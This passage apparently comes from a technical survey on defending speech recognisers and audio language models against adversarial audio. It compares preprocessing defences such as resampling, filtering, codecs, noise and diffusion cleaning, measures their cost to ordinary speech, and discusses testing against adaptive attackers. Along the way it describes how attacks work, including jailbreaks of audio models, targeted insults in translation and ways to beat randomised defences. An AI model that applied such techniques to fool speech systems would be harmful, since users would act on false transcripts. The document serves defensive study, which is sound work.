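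| Treatment | Random noise | T-SemAttack | Damage undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9% | 103.9% | – |
| Resampling | 5.3% | 55.8% | 47% |
| Pitch shifting | 3.7% | 70.6% | 32% |
| Band-pass filter | 20.3% | 71.1% | 32% |
| Rounding the samples | 3.0% | 73.4% | 30% |
| Rebuilding from a mel spectrogram | 6.6% | 59.0% | 44% |
| Noise reduction (DeepFilterNet3) | 1.1% | 37.8% | 64% |
| AudioPure | 8.7% | 21.6% | 80% |

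Resampling reduced transcription errors more than the other two low-compute transforms, but the word error rate (WER) was still above 50%. AudioPure did far better, though its worst transcript had a WER of 92%.

Zhang and colleagues did not run the treatments on clean speech, so the column for random noise is the nearest guide to how many errors each one would add for an ordinary user. Resampling added 1.4 percentage points of error, pitch shifting added none, and the band-pass filter multiplied the errors by five. The filter's random placement may well explain this, because about half of its possible centre frequencies lie above 3,000 Hz, well above the two lowest formants of most vowels. A fixed filter that keeps 300 to 5,000 Hz should add far fewer errors, but how well it would protect cannot be judged from this test.

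DeepFilterNet3, a noise-reduction network, looks better than any of the low-compute transforms in both columns, but on Whisper it only reduced the WER from 125.9% to 114.0%. The attackers had used Whisper's encoder to compute the attack, which probably made the attack on Whisper harder to undo. Resampling, pitch shifting and filtering might also do worse on Whisper, but Zhang and colleagues tested them only on VibeVoice-ASR.

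### When the attack changes

The order of the treatments differs for two older attacks in the same test: AudioShield, which disguises people's speech from commercial recognisers, and E2E-VGuard, which protects recordings of a voice against cloning.

| Treatment | E2E-VGuard | AudioShield |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6% | 51.3% |
| Resampling | 13.8% | 16.0% |
| Pitch shifting | 10.3% | 13.4% |
| Band-pass filter | 28.9% | 23.9% |
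| Rounding the samples | 9.4% | 14.7% |
| AudioPure | 13.9% | 37.5% |

The T-SemAttack results alone are a poor basis for choosing a transform against AudioShield, where pitch shifting works better than resampling and AudioPure is the worst of the five defences.

In these figures, rounding the samples seems to undo most of AudioShield's damage. That is hard to believe, because rounding barely changes a recording, while AudioShield changes the waveform by more than the level of the speech itself. The 14.7% WER after rounding is also suspiciously close to AudioShield's undefended WER of 15.2% on LibriTTS, another dataset in the paper. E2E-VGuard shows the same pattern, with 9.4% after rounding and 8.3% undefended on LibriTTS.

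The paper states that the defence test used Seed-TTS, the collection used for the undefended figures in both tables. The noise reduction results fit Seed-TTS better than LibriTTS, because DeepFilterNet3 brought the WER on noisy speech down to 1.1%, well below the 2.2% for clean LibriTTS recordings. But if the test did use LibriTTS, the undefended WER for T-SemAttack was 63.6% instead of 103.9%. Resampling would then have undone only 13% of the damage, and pitch shifting and filtering would have made the transcripts slightly worse. AudioPure would still come first and resampling would still beat pitch shifting and filtering, so the ranking for T-SemAttack is more reliable than the percentages.

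### Fragile attacks on a speech translator

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) found a different ranking in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks*. They attacked Seamless, a system that translates speech directly into text or speech in another language, and tried to make it produce insults such as "Shame on you". They tried five target sentences on 12 recordings in six languages, for a total of 60 attempts. They counted an attempt as successful if the English translation was close enough in meaning to the target.

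| Treatment | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| None | 52 of 60 |
| Random noise, SNR 64 dB | 45 of 60 |
| Low-pass filter at 6,000 Hz | 35 of 60 |
| MP3 at 64 kilobits per second | 27 of 60 |
| Resampling to 12,000 Hz | 21 of 60 |
| Rounding to 8 bits | 12 of 60 |

The filter at 6,000 Hz stopped 17 of the 52 attacks, even though the attack confines its perturbation to between 1,000 and 4,000 Hz, which the filter should leave intact. More surprisingly, noise at an SNR of 64 dB stopped seven attacks. For speech with a typical amplitude of 0.05, this noise changes each sample by about one step on the 16-bit scale, and saving the file in an ordinary format makes changes nearly as large.

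The likely reason is that Liu and colleagues' program stops computing the perturbation as soon as the translation matches the target, so many of the attacks only just work and almost any disturbance can break them. An attacker who let the program run longer would probably get a more robust perturbation, and all the defences would look less effective.

This also makes the test a poor guide to noise injection. Rounding to 8 bits leaves errors with a standard deviation of about 0.0023, which for the same speech is like adding noise at 27 dB. Rounding did best in this test, so noise at 27 dB might have done about as well.

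Resampling to 12,000 Hz and filtering at 6,000 Hz should be nearly the same operation, but the gap between 21 and 35 successes is probably too wide to be due to chance. Crude interpolation could explain it, as could a failure to restore the original sampling rate, which would speed the sound up by a third.

None of the treatments recovered the speaker's meaning. Liu and colleagues scored each translation's similarity to the original meaning. On this measure, paraphrases in their examples score between 0.56 and 0.71 and unrelated sentences below 0.1. The score was 0.03 under attack, 0.10 after resampling and 0.14 after rounding. Someone reading the subtitles would usually not see the insult, but the translation would still be wrong.

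### How compression differs

Like the second filter in *DOMPTEUR*, MP3 uses a model of hearing to find sounds that louder ones mask. It stores these sounds coarsely or discards them, so unlike a band-pass filter, it can remove a faint perturbation from the middle of the speech band. *Never Stop Speaking* (2026), which presents a denial-of-service attack on speech language models, attributes the effect of compression on its perturbations to this loss of fine detail.

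*ADAGIO* (Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues, 2018) tested MP3 and AMR, a format for mobile phone calls, against the Carlini and Wagner attack on DeepSpeech, using 500 adversarial waveforms made from 100 Common Voice recordings. The attack produced the exact target text 92% of the time without a defence and never after either compression. Compression was much less effective at restoring the original transcript. The WER on attacked recordings fell from 129% to 78% with MP3 and 67% with AMR. On benign speech, MP3 raised the WER only from 37% to 40%, while AMR raised it to 49%. The attack ran for only 100 steps, so these perturbations were probably fragile too.

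Neural codecs are networks that learn to compress sound. An encoder turns each short stretch of audio into a list of numbers, $r_1$, and looks for the nearest entry, $q_1$, in a stored table called a codebook. A second codebook approximates whatever the first one missed, and so on:

$$r_{k+1}=r_k-q_k$$

A decoder then turns the sum of the chosen entries back into sound. A small perturbation changes the chosen entry in a codebook only if it pushes the numbers closer to a different one. With few codebooks the codec loses some of the speech, and with many it also preserves the perturbation.

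*Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan, 2026) compared three neural codecs with MP3 and Opus, a common format for internet calls. The tests used 1,000 LibriSpeech recordings and an untargeted attack that did not account for the codec and changed no sample by more than 0.001. All the formats encoded audio at about 4.5 kilobits per second, except MP3, which cannot go below 8.

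| Treatment | Whisper base | wav2vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, no codec | 5.3% | 3.9% |
| Attack, no codec | 38.5% | 10.1% |
| Attack, MP3 | 19.6% | 17.5% |
| Attack, Opus | 19.2% | 16.7% |
| Attack, EnCodec | 10.5% | 5.7% |
| Attack, DAC | 11.1% | 6.3% |
| Attack, Mimi | 8.9% | 5.2% |

MP3 and Opus compression halved Whisper's errors but increased those of wav2vec 2.0. The attack had done wav2vec 2.0 little harm, and compression this severe damages speech more than the attack did. MP3 at 64 kilobits per second would do less damage but would also keep more of the perturbation.

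The neural codecs' advantage is less certain than it appears in the table. Prescott and colleagues also tried two attacks that take the codec into account. One of them calculates its perturbation as if the codec left the audio unchanged. With a perturbation cap five times as high, this attack gave Whisper behind EnCodec a WER of only 7.1%, compared with 10.5% for the attack that ignored the codec. Accounting for the codec and allowing a louder perturbation should not make an attack weaker, so the calculation must have gone wrong.

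The other attack replaces the choice of a single codebook entry with a weighted blend of entries, so that it can compute gradients through this step. It caused many more errors when the codec used a small or moderate number of codebooks. A moderate number had often worked best against the unprepared attack, but this advantage mostly disappeared against the blended one.

EnCodec also did well in a small test by Sadasivan and colleagues on Qwen2-Audio, using their "Hey Qwen" noise. It stopped the digital version of the attack at every setting from 1.5 to 12 kilobits per second and half the time at 24, and it stopped the version re-recorded through the air at every setting. Spectral gating, which turns down sound below an estimated noise level at each frequency, was much less reliable. At full strength it stopped all the re-recorded attacks but only 30% of the digital ones, and at three-quarters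 strength it stopped none. Changing the sampling rate gave mixed results with the same noise. The clips contained no speech, so the test doesn't show how EnCodec or gating would affect a real request.

### Cleaning with a diffusion model

Resampling, filtering, pitch shifting and noise injection all work without any knowledge of what speech sounds like. AudioPure has that knowledge, because its diffusion model learned from recordings of speech. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model*, give the formula for its first stage, which adds Gaussian noise $z$:

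$$x_n=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_n}\;x+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_n}\;z$$

The number $\bar\alpha_n$ starts just below 1 and falls with each step $n$, so more steps mean more noise. With $\bar\alpha_n=0.9999$, for example, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01. The diffusion model then removes the noise in the same number of steps, each time making the sound more like the model's training data. Ideally, this also removes the perturbation.

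Wu and colleagues tested this on a classifier of single spoken digits. Three steps of noise lowered accuracy on benign recordings from 100% to 97%. The table shows accuracy under short white-box attacks that take the cleaning into account.

| Largest change to a sample | No cleaning | 1 step | 3 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 3% | 94% | 89% | 84% | 67% |
| 0.008 | 0% | 27% | 85% | 84% | 68% |
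| 0.016 | 0% | 0% | 53% | 69% | 63% |

As with plain noise injection, louder perturbations need more noise, but too much noise also hides the digit.

The resemblance to noise injection may go further. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* tests AudioPure with and without its second stage, which cleans the audio after noise is added. The test measures the equal error rate, at which a system that checks speakers' identities rejects genuine speakers as often as it accepts impostors. An attack raised this rate from 1.25% to 69.35%. One step of noise followed by cleaning lowered it to 3.85%, while the noise alone lowered it to 4.05% in less than a tenth of the computing time.

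Transcription probably depends more on the cleaning, because hiss hides consonants that a recogniser needs. But Zhang and colleagues did not test the noise alone, so it is unclear how much of AudioPure's 80% came from it. A defender considering diffusion cleaning should first test plain noise at the same level, since adding noise takes almost no compute.

AudioPure also comes from work on single words. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes WavePurifier as extending the idea to longer utterances. If Zhang and colleagues used a diffusion model trained on spoken digits, that could explain why AudioPure more than doubled the errors on noisy but unattacked sentences.

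### Combining transforms

Two transforms are worth combining only if they disturb different features of the signal. Resampling through 8,000 Hz already acts as a low-pass filter at 4,000 Hz, so adding that filter gives almost no extra protection. It can also weaken speech just below 4,000 Hz, because two Butterworth filters in a row reduce a tone at their cut-off to 50% of its amplitude, compared with 71% for one. Adding a high-pass filter at 200 or 300 Hz to resampling makes more sense, although few attacks seem to depend on such low frequencies.

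Band-pass filtering and noise injection complement each other because the filter removes frequencies outside the speech band, and the noise masks part of the adversarial perturbation that remains inside it. Resampling deletes high frequencies and pitch shifting moves the rest, so these two also do different things.

Zhang and colleagues tested each transform separately, but their figures allow a rough estimate for a pair. Resampling left 53% of T-SemAttack's damage and pitch shifting left 68%. If the two worked independently, together they would leave about 36%, for a WER of about 38%. The actual WER would probably be higher, because the parts of a perturbation that survive one transform may be those most likely to survive another. Even 38% is well above the 21.6% WER with AudioPure.

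As transforms are combined, the damage to ordinary speech can grow faster than the protection. An "f" may still be recognisable after a filter removes its high frequencies or after a faint hiss is added, but the two together can make it unrecognisable. Each transform therefore needs a milder setting in a combination than on its own, and tests on benign speech have to cover the whole chain.

The order matters whenever one step moves or adds frequencies. Suppose a program raises the pitch by four semitones and then resamples through 8,000 Hz. The resampling removes everything above 4,000 Hz, which was above 3,175 Hz before the shift. In the opposite order, the speech keeps its original content up to 4,000 Hz, and the shift moves the top of it to 5,040 Hz. Resampling first therefore keeps more of the speech when the pitch goes up and less when it goes down, though the loss is the same for every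 recording.

Noise should usually be added after filtering and pitch shifting. If the program adds it earlier, the filter removes part of it and the pitch shifter's phase vocoder can turn the rest into wavering tones. Noise added at the end also masks any perturbation that leaks through the filter's slope. The exception is noise reduction, which has to come after the noise it is meant to remove.

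### Choosing a transform at random

A program can also pick a different transform for each recording, which adds randomness even when each transform is predictable. *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition* (2022) sorts transforms by whether an attacker can calculate gradients through them and whether they always give the same output. Clean resampling at a fixed rate is easy for an attacker on both counts. MP3 is predictable but blocks the ordinary gradient calculation. Noise injection allows that calculation, but its output is random.

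Against an attacker who has not prepared for any defence, choosing a transform at random only averages the results of better and worse ones. Choosing between resampling and pitch shifting with equal probability would have given a WER of about 63% against T-SemAttack, compared with 56% for always resampling.

A prepared attacker has less to fear than the number of transforms suggests, because many attacks can be repeated. Suppose a perturbation survives one of three transforms, and the program picks among them with equal probability. The attack then works one time in three. An attacker who plays the sound three times succeeds at least once with a probability of

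$$1-\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^3\approx 70\%$$

A voice assistant can prevent this by applying each of the three transforms separately to every recording and refusing to act unless the transcripts agree. That takes three transcriptions, or four if the original is also transcribed, and causes more false alarms. As with the voting detectors for single words, the extra transforms help only if they fail on different attacks.

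### Matching the choice to the situation

The table gives a first option to test in each situation, assuming that the attacker has not designed the perturbation to survive the defence.

| Situation | First option to test | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Voice assistant with a fixed recogniser | Alarm based on a copy resampled through 6,000 Hz | Ordinary users keep the original transcript |
| Captions or dictation, recogniser can be retrained | Noise at about 14 dB with noise training, and a vote if computing power allows | Restores many words at a small cost |
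| Captions or dictation, recogniser fixed | Resampling through 8,000 to 12,000 Hz | Cheap, with a modest cost, but restores only part of the text |
| Telephone calls | Added noise | The line has already removed the high frequencies |
| Audio language model facing very quiet attacks | Noise at about 48 dB | Stopped nearly all unprepared jailbreaks in one study |
| Loud attacks, with a graphics processor available | Stronger noise, then noise reduction or diffusion cleaning | Cheap transforms leave too much of the damage |
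| Many child users, or one-word commands in a tonal language | Any transform except pitch shifting | A shift may push voices or tones out of the familiar range |

Some systems fit more than one row. A bank's telephone assistant needs an alarm, but resampling a call through 6,000 Hz would remove only the frequencies between 3,000 and 3,400 Hz. Comparing transcripts of the original call and a noisy copy is a better starting point.

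## Measuring and reducing the cost to ordinary speech

How much a transform reduces accuracy on ordinary speech depends on the recogniser, the microphones and the speakers, so published figures are only a guide to which settings to try. A defender has to measure the loss on attack-free recordings like those the system will receive.

### A paired test

The basic test uses every recording twice:

1. People write down the correct text of a few hundred ordinary clips.
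2. The recogniser transcribes each clip as it is, and again after the transform.
3. A program standardises spelling, numbers and punctuation in the same way in all the texts, then counts the errors.
4. The program subtracts the errors without the transform from the errors with it, clip by clip.

If clip $i$ has $n_i$ words, $e_i$ errors without the transform and $e'_i$ errors with it, the rise in word error rate (WER) is

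$$\Delta=\frac{\sum_i (e'_i-e_i)}{\sum_i n_i}$$

Adding up the errors before dividing keeps a misheard "yes" from counting as much as a ruined sentence of 20 words.

$\Delta$ needs a confidence interval, which is usually computed with the bootstrap. With 450 clips, the program draws 450 at random with replacement, so some clips appear several times and others not at all. It then recalculates $\Delta$, keeping the two transcripts of each clip together. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the $\Delta$ values form the interval. If a few people recorded most of the clips, the program should draw speakers instead of clips, because errors on one person's recordings tend to be correlated.

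Testing the same clips with and without the transform makes the confidence interval much narrower. Suppose each clip has ten words and the standard deviation of errors per clip is 1. If the transform changes the error count in only one clip in ten, by one word up or down, 450 pairs give an interval of about ±0.3 percentage points. Two separate sets of 450 clips would give about ±1.3 points, which is too wide to detect most of the accuracy losses that matter here.

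Two extra runs help catch faults in the measurement. Transcribing the untouched clips a second time shows how much the transcripts vary on their own, as they may with audio language models that choose words partly at random. Running the program with the transform switched off shows whether file conversion alone causes errors.

The test should use the recogniser that the defender will run, because de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann (2026), in *Too Good to Be True*, found that WER depends heavily on the recogniser and on how a program standardises the text. *REMORA* (2026), which describes a voice assistant for personal memories, gives an extreme case. The recogniser transcribed mixed Hindi and English in Latin letters, but the reference transcripts were in Devanagari, so much of the measured error came from the mismatch of scripts.

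Testing four transforms on six groups of speakers makes 24 comparisons, and about one of them will look statistically significant by chance. *AegisVox* (2026), a study of privacy protection for medical conversations, corrects for multiple comparisons. It scored whether processing preserved the order of events in a conversation. Room noise at a signal-to-noise ratio of 12 dB lowered the score by 0.121 (interval 0.064 to 0.175). Poor microphones or band-pass filtering lowered it by 0.056, but that drop was no longer significant after the correction.

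### Why clean read speech understates the cost

Most public test collections contain recordings of people reading aloud in quiet rooms. In *Back to Basics*, Tay, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested seven recognisers on read sentences and conversation. One distortion they applied imitates GSM, the format of early digital mobile phones. It lowers the sampling rate to 8,000 Hz, compresses the sound and restores the rate to 16,000 Hz. The table shows how many percentage points this added to the average error rate, measured as WER for English and character error rate for the other languages.

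| Language | Read sentences | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| English | +1.1 | +3.0 |
| Chinese | +1.6 | +10.4 |
| Japanese | +5.4 | +14.1 |
| Korean | +2.0 | +28.0 |

People reading aloud pronounce their words clearly, and a recogniser can often use the rest of a well-formed sentence to identify an unclear word. In conversation people swallow syllables and break off, which gives the recogniser less context to use. Even without distortion, the English error rate was 19.9% in conversation and 4.1% on read sentences.

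The recogniser that does better on clean speech may do worse on degraded speech. In *TeleASR-Amharic* (2026), one recogniser's WER rose from 31.6% on studio recordings to 84.3% on simulated telephone audio, while another's rose from 40.6% to 49.3%.

Developers can also tune recognisers to public collections. Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, found that the highest-scoring open models often reproduce mistakes in a collection's official transcripts, and sometimes output the official text for words that the researchers had silenced. This behaviour can persist under added noise or echo, so a transform may look less harmful on a public collection than it is. The official transcripts also limit precision, since about 3% of the words in one popular collection, VoxPopuli, had a probable error, which is more than many mild transforms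 add to the error rate.

Fresh recordings from real or volunteer users avoid both problems. They should include quiet and noisy rooms, telephone calls, accents, children, and high and low voices, with enough clips of each kind to report its results separately. Recordings for testing a voice assistant should also include very short commands, because the seven recognisers in *Back to Basics* had WERs of 39% to 74% on English utterances of fewer than six words, before any distortion.

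Synthetic voices are a poor substitute for real ones when measuring word error rate (WER). Tay and colleagues had a speech synthesiser read the same texts as real children, and the large Whisper model's WER was 3.7% on the synthetic voices but 21.7% on the children's.

If real noisy recordings are scarce, a defender can simulate them. *Winning the Leaderboard, Losing the Distribution* (2026) turns 100 Turkish sentences into 20 versions each by combining background noise at 20, 10 and 0 dB with four levels of compression. A program testing a defence should add the noise or simulate the telephone line before applying the transform, as in real use. A hundred sentences can reveal a severe drop in accuracy but are too few to measure a drop of half a percentage point.

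### When a few clips decide the average

Across 1,000 clips of ten words each, a transform that causes one wrong word in each of 400 clips raises the WER by four percentage points. The WER rises by the same amount if the recogniser adds 400 invented words to one clip and the transcripts of the other 999 stay the same. Most users would notice the first problem, but almost none would notice the second.

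An average can also make serious failures look harmless. If ten of the 1,000 clips lose every word, the WER rises by only one point, but ten users get nothing useful. A test report should therefore include the share of clips that got worse and the share with more than half their words wrong. Tay and colleagues use the 90th percentile, the WER that only the worst tenth of clips exceed. As they increased the echo on recordings for Qwen2-Audio, the 90th percentile rose faster than the average. They suggest treating the point where it starts to climb steeply as the limit.

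A wide bootstrap interval can also reveal such clips. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) measured a WER of 19.0% for Whisper large-v3 on 511 clips of Indian-accented English, with an interval from 9.5% to 43.5%. The interval for the medium-sized Whisper model on the same clips was only 11.8% to 14.6%.

A single clip could explain most of the difference. The 511 clips contain 5,154 words, and the large model inserted 495 words that nobody said, compared with 79 for the medium one. If about 400 of the 495 came from one clip in which the model got stuck in a loop, a bootstrap sample without that clip would have a WER of about 11%, and one that included it four times would have about 42%. These figures are close to the two ends of the published interval. Ginjala and colleagues conclude that Whisper large-v3 is prone to hallucinating on Indian accents.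 They quote milder hallucinations from other clips, but the size of the effect may depend on one or a few recordings. Anyone who finds such a wide interval should listen to the worst clips before drawing a conclusion.

### What recognisers tolerate

The telephone tests in *Back to Basics* are a good guide to how much resampling through 8,000 Hz harms the recognition of ordinary speech, because they resample the audio to that rate and back. They also compress it, which does some extra damage, so resampling alone should usually do no more harm than the tests show. Besides GSM, they cover G.711, the format of landlines and many internet calls. The table gives the WER on read English sentences.

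| Recogniser | Original | G.711 | GSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.8% | 2.9% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o Transcribe | 2.8% | 2.9% | 3.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.6% | 3.5% | 4.2% |
| Scribe V1 | 3.6% | 4.2% | 4.3% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 4.9% |
| Nova 2 | 6.0% | 6.6% | 7.9% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 5.8% | 48.3% | 8.8% |

Removing the frequencies above 4,000 Hz hardly affects how well six of the seven recognisers transcribe clearly read English. The earlier recogniser DeepSpeech lost about four points from the same cut.

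Narrower bandwidth cannot be the main cause of Qwen2-Audio's 48.3%, because GSM removes the same frequencies and compresses the speech more heavily without causing the same problem. G.711 also made no difference to the model's results on read Chinese. In one published failure on telephone audio, the transcript repeats "[sigh]" in a loop, and such loops could produce a figure like this. A defender who tested only GSM would have missed the problem.

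Shah and colleagues tested a wider range of distortions on models up to 2024. The table shows the rise in WER on LibriSpeech, in percentage points, averaged over four levels of severity. For white noise, the levels are SNRs of 30, 20, 10 and 0 dB. The processing column combines resampling (from 12,000 down to 2,000 Hz), low-pass filters (from 4,000 down to 500 Hz), high-pass filters (from 500 up to 3,000 Hz) and strong amplification.

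| Recogniser | WER, clean | Processing | White noise | Pitch, speed and other effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parakeet, 1.1 billion parameters | 1.6% | +5.1 | +1.8 | +3.7 |
| Canary | 1.7% | +12.3 | +2.7 | +12.7 |
| Whisper large-v2 | 3.9% | +6.9 | +3.5 | +1.6 |
| Whisper small | 4.3% | +27.9 | +5.4 | +4.5 |
| Whisper base | 5.9% | +63.6 | +11.0 | +14.8 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 3.0% | +24.7 | +28.2 | +15.8 |

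(The paper labels these figures as adjusted for difficulty, but they are almost certainly plain percentage points. Dividing them by the published difficulty scores gives the adjusted averages in the main results.)

On clean speech, Whisper base has an error rate only two percentage points higher than the large model's, but processing adds nine times as many errors for base as for the large model. A small model that runs on a phone therefore needs its own test. The averages include settings that no defender would choose, such as a low-pass filter at 500 Hz, so a sensible setting should add far fewer errors than the processing column shows.

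The white noise figures also need care because they seem inconsistent with Olivier and Raj's. If the average rise over four noise levels is 3.5 points, the rise at 0 dB can be at most 14 points, unless noise improved the results at the other levels. Olivier and Raj measured a rise of 31 points at 0 dB for an earlier large Whisper model. The model versions differ, and the two teams may also have measured the noise level differently, for instance by including or leaving out pauses.

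Ordinary background noise does less harm to some newer systems. Ginjala and colleagues found that recorded noise as loud as the speech raised the WER from 4.7% to 7.4% for Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, a recogniser built on a large language model, and from 7.8% to 12.1% for Whisper large-v3. Recorded noise often leaves gaps in time or frequency that white noise would fill, so these figures probably understate the harm from noise injection.

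Speeding up the sound, as happens when a program lowers the sampling rate without restoring it, causes more recognition errors. *PAREDA* (2026), a collection of accented research discussions, includes a test at 1.5 times normal speed. There, the error rate of OpenAI's Whisper service rose from about 18% to 26% for Australian speakers and from 10% to 15% for Indian speakers.

None of these tests shows how much a pitch shift of one or two semitones harms ordinary speech. Shah and colleagues started at three semitones, and Ginjala and colleagues left out pitch shifting and filtering because the earlier study had covered them.

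### Differences between speakers

The same noise can cost some speakers several points and others nothing. Ginjala and colleagues give the WER of Qwen3-ASR-1.7B by accent, with and without background noise at 10 dB:

| Accent | Clips | Clean | Noise at 10 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian | 511 | 7.8% | 11.3% |
| African | 51 | 8.0% | 11.5% |
| English | 381 | 6.7% | 8.0% |
| US | 1,193 | 5.8% | 7.4% |
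| Australian | 98 | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| Canadian | 99 | 4.6% | 3.9% |

The increase for Indian accents is about 180 words and is unlikely to be due to chance. The apparent improvement for Canadian accents is uncertain because it is only about seven words, and the African figure is uncertain because it comes from only 51 clips. Before the test, this model had the smallest gap between accents of the nine compared, so a small gap on clean speech does not guarantee a small one after a transform.

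The rise in each group's error rate, in percentage points, is a better measure of unfairness than the ratio between the worst and the best group. When Ginjala and colleagues silenced 30% of the audio, the ratio between ethnic groups shrank for every model, because the transcripts had become bad for every group.

Speech recognisers are already least accurate for children, so children can least tolerate a further loss of accuracy. Across the seven recognisers in *Back to Basics*, the WER on undistorted English was 18% to 29% for children, 2% to 7% for people with various accents, and at most 3% for older adults. *Back to Basics* does not test children's voices combined with telephone compression or noise, so how much these would raise the WER for children is unknown.

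Whether recognisers make more errors on men's or women's speech depends on the collection. Shah and colleagues found more errors on women's speech in LibriSpeech but on men's in three other collections. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had a WER of 8.0% for both men and women on Common Voice, but 6.8% for men and 3.1% for women on a collection in which everyone read from the same prompts. For pitch shifting, grouping clips by the measured pitch of the voice makes more sense than grouping them by gender, because the transform changes pitch.

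### Reducing the cost

The simplest way to reduce the harm to ordinary speech is to use a milder setting, which requires only testing. Average WER can guide the choice, but measuring individual clips gives a firmer limit. *Audio LLMs Know When They Can't Hear You* (2026) defines a critical SNR for each clip as the lowest SNR at which the WER stays within a chosen limit, such as 10%. A defender can calculate this for every clip and choose a noise level that, say, 95% of them tolerate. The same method works for filter cut-offs, sampling rates and pitch shifts.

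Training the recogniser on transformed speech can recover most of the accuracy lost on ordinary speech, as it did for the retrained models in *DOMPTEUR* and the noise-trained DeepSpeech2. But Baranger and Maison (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Speech Command Recognition Models*, found that training with noise made spoken-command classifiers more robust only in some configurations. A defender who cannot retrain can switch to a recogniser that transcribes transformed speech more accurately. Finding one requires running the paired test on several candidates and comparing their WERs after the transform.

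Enhancement means cleaning the sound after the transform, usually with a noise-reduction network. It needs no access to the recogniser, but it often makes modern recognisers less accurate. *When De-noising Hurts* (2025) describes a test on medical speech in which noise reduction raised the error rate of every recogniser, even on the original recordings, by 1.3 to 3.2 percentage points. *When Audio Separation Hurts Zero-Shot ASR* (2026) cites earlier work with mixed results, including a method that achieved a relative reduction in errors of more than 30%. Recognisers trained on noisy speech can probably use faint details that a noise reducer removes. Enhancement is therefore most promising when the defender has added a lot of noise and the recogniser handles noise badly.

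A defender cannot also rely on enhancement to undo the attack. In *A Study of the Removability of Speaker-Adversarial Perturbations*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) studied perturbations that hide a speaker's identity. Methods with no knowledge of the attack failed to restore the original speech and made the speech less useful. Even networks trained on pairs of original and attacked recordings hardly reduced the perturbations that an attacker computed step by step for each recording.

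Voting over noisy copies also works with a fixed recogniser, but a customer who pays by the minute pays 16 times as much for 16 copies.

For people who cannot retrain the model, the best option is to use the transform only to raise an alarm, provided that a person or system can act on the alarm.

### When the defence pays

Whether a defence is worth its cost depends on how common attacks are. Let $w$ be the number of words per clip, $c$ the cost of one wrong word, $r$ the share of attacks that the defence stops and $H$ the harm that a successful attack does. If a share $q$ of clips are attacks, and $q$ is small, the benefit exceeds the cost when

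$$q>\frac{w\,\Delta\,c}{r\,H}$$

For this example, we assume that clips have ten words, that a transform stops half of all attacks, and that correcting a wrong word takes nine seconds, which costs five cents at $20 an hour. *Back to Basics* suggests two values for $\Delta$: 0.6 points, the rise for Whisper large-v3 with G.711 on read English, and 3.0 points, the average rise for English conversation with GSM.

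Over a million benign clips, the defence adds 60,000 wrong words at the first value, costing $3,000, and 300,000 at the second, costing $15,000. If one clip in 100,000 is an attack, a million clips include ten attacks, of which the defence stops five. To justify the cost, each of those five would have to do at least $600 of harm at the first value, or $3,000 at the second. The table gives the attack rate at which the defence breaks even.

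| Harm per successful attack | Rise of 0.6 points | Rise of 3.0 points |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 1 in 8,300 clips | 1 in 1,700 |
| $500 | 1 in 83,000 | 1 in 17,000 |
| $5,000 | 1 in 830,000 | 1 in 170,000 |
| $50,000 | 1 in 8.3 million | 1 in 1.7 million |

On these assumptions, transforming every recording makes sense for a bank that takes payment orders by voice, but hardly for captions on home videos.

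An alarm is often cheaper than a transform. Suppose that, in a million short clips, an alarm catches nine of the ten attacks and flags 1% of benign clips, and that confirming a request costs a user five cents. The 10,000 false alarms then cost $500. If transcribing every clip a second time costs another $400, the total is $900, or $100 for each attack caught, compared with $600 for the cheaper of the two transforms.

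Counting every wrong word equally may distort the comparison. The 60,000 extra errors could be 60,000 small slips, or 150 transcripts with 400 invented words each. An invented passage takes seconds to delete, but if it has replaced a doctor's dictation, the loss is far greater than the number of wrong words would indicate. A defender who finds many ruined clips should count them separately and give them more weight. The upper end of the interval for $\Delta$ is also a safer choice than the middle.

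The share of attacks stopped is the least certain number, because most published figures come from tests in which the attacker did not expect the defence. If attackers who expect it reduce that share from one half to one twentieth, attacks have to be ten times as common, or ten times as harmful, before the same transform is worth using.

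## Testing the defence against an attacker who knows it

An attacker who expects a transform can treat it as the first layer of the recogniser. If $C$ is the recogniser and $T$ the transform, the attacker uses the same kind of program as before to compute a perturbation for $C(T(x))$ instead of $C(x)$. Most published success rates for defences come from perturbations computed for $C(x)$ alone. These rates are weak evidence of security because they only show that the defences easily break attacks that were not designed to withstand them.

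Yang and colleagues' early detector compares the transcript of the first part of a recording with the transcript of the whole. They tested it against attackers who knew some of its details. Hussain and colleagues report that a later team computed perturbations for several lengths of the first part at once. These perturbations fooled the detector every time and added little noise.

### What an honest test requires

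The attacker should know the recogniser's parameters, the transform and all its settings, such as the sampling rate, the cut-offs and the alarm threshold. Real attackers may know less, but the software is often public, and an attacker unsure of the sampling rate can prepare for several. The defence should rely only on the secrecy of random numbers that the program draws afresh for each recording. Joshi, Villalba and colleagues (2021), in *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, exclude attackers unaware of the defence from their speaker recognition tests, on the grounds that such attackers make a defence look better than it is.

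The attack also needs enough steps. A transform can slow the search without preventing it from succeeding, so a failure after 100 steps may only mean that the search stopped too soon. Researchers should add steps and try other step sizes until neither improves the attack.

Finally, the test has to report how loud the perturbation is, because an attacker with no loudness limit can always succeed, if only by drowning out the speaker with a recording of the command. The tester can cap the loudness and count the successful attacks, or let the program find the quietest perturbation that works and compare its level with the level needed without the defence.

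### Working backwards through a transform

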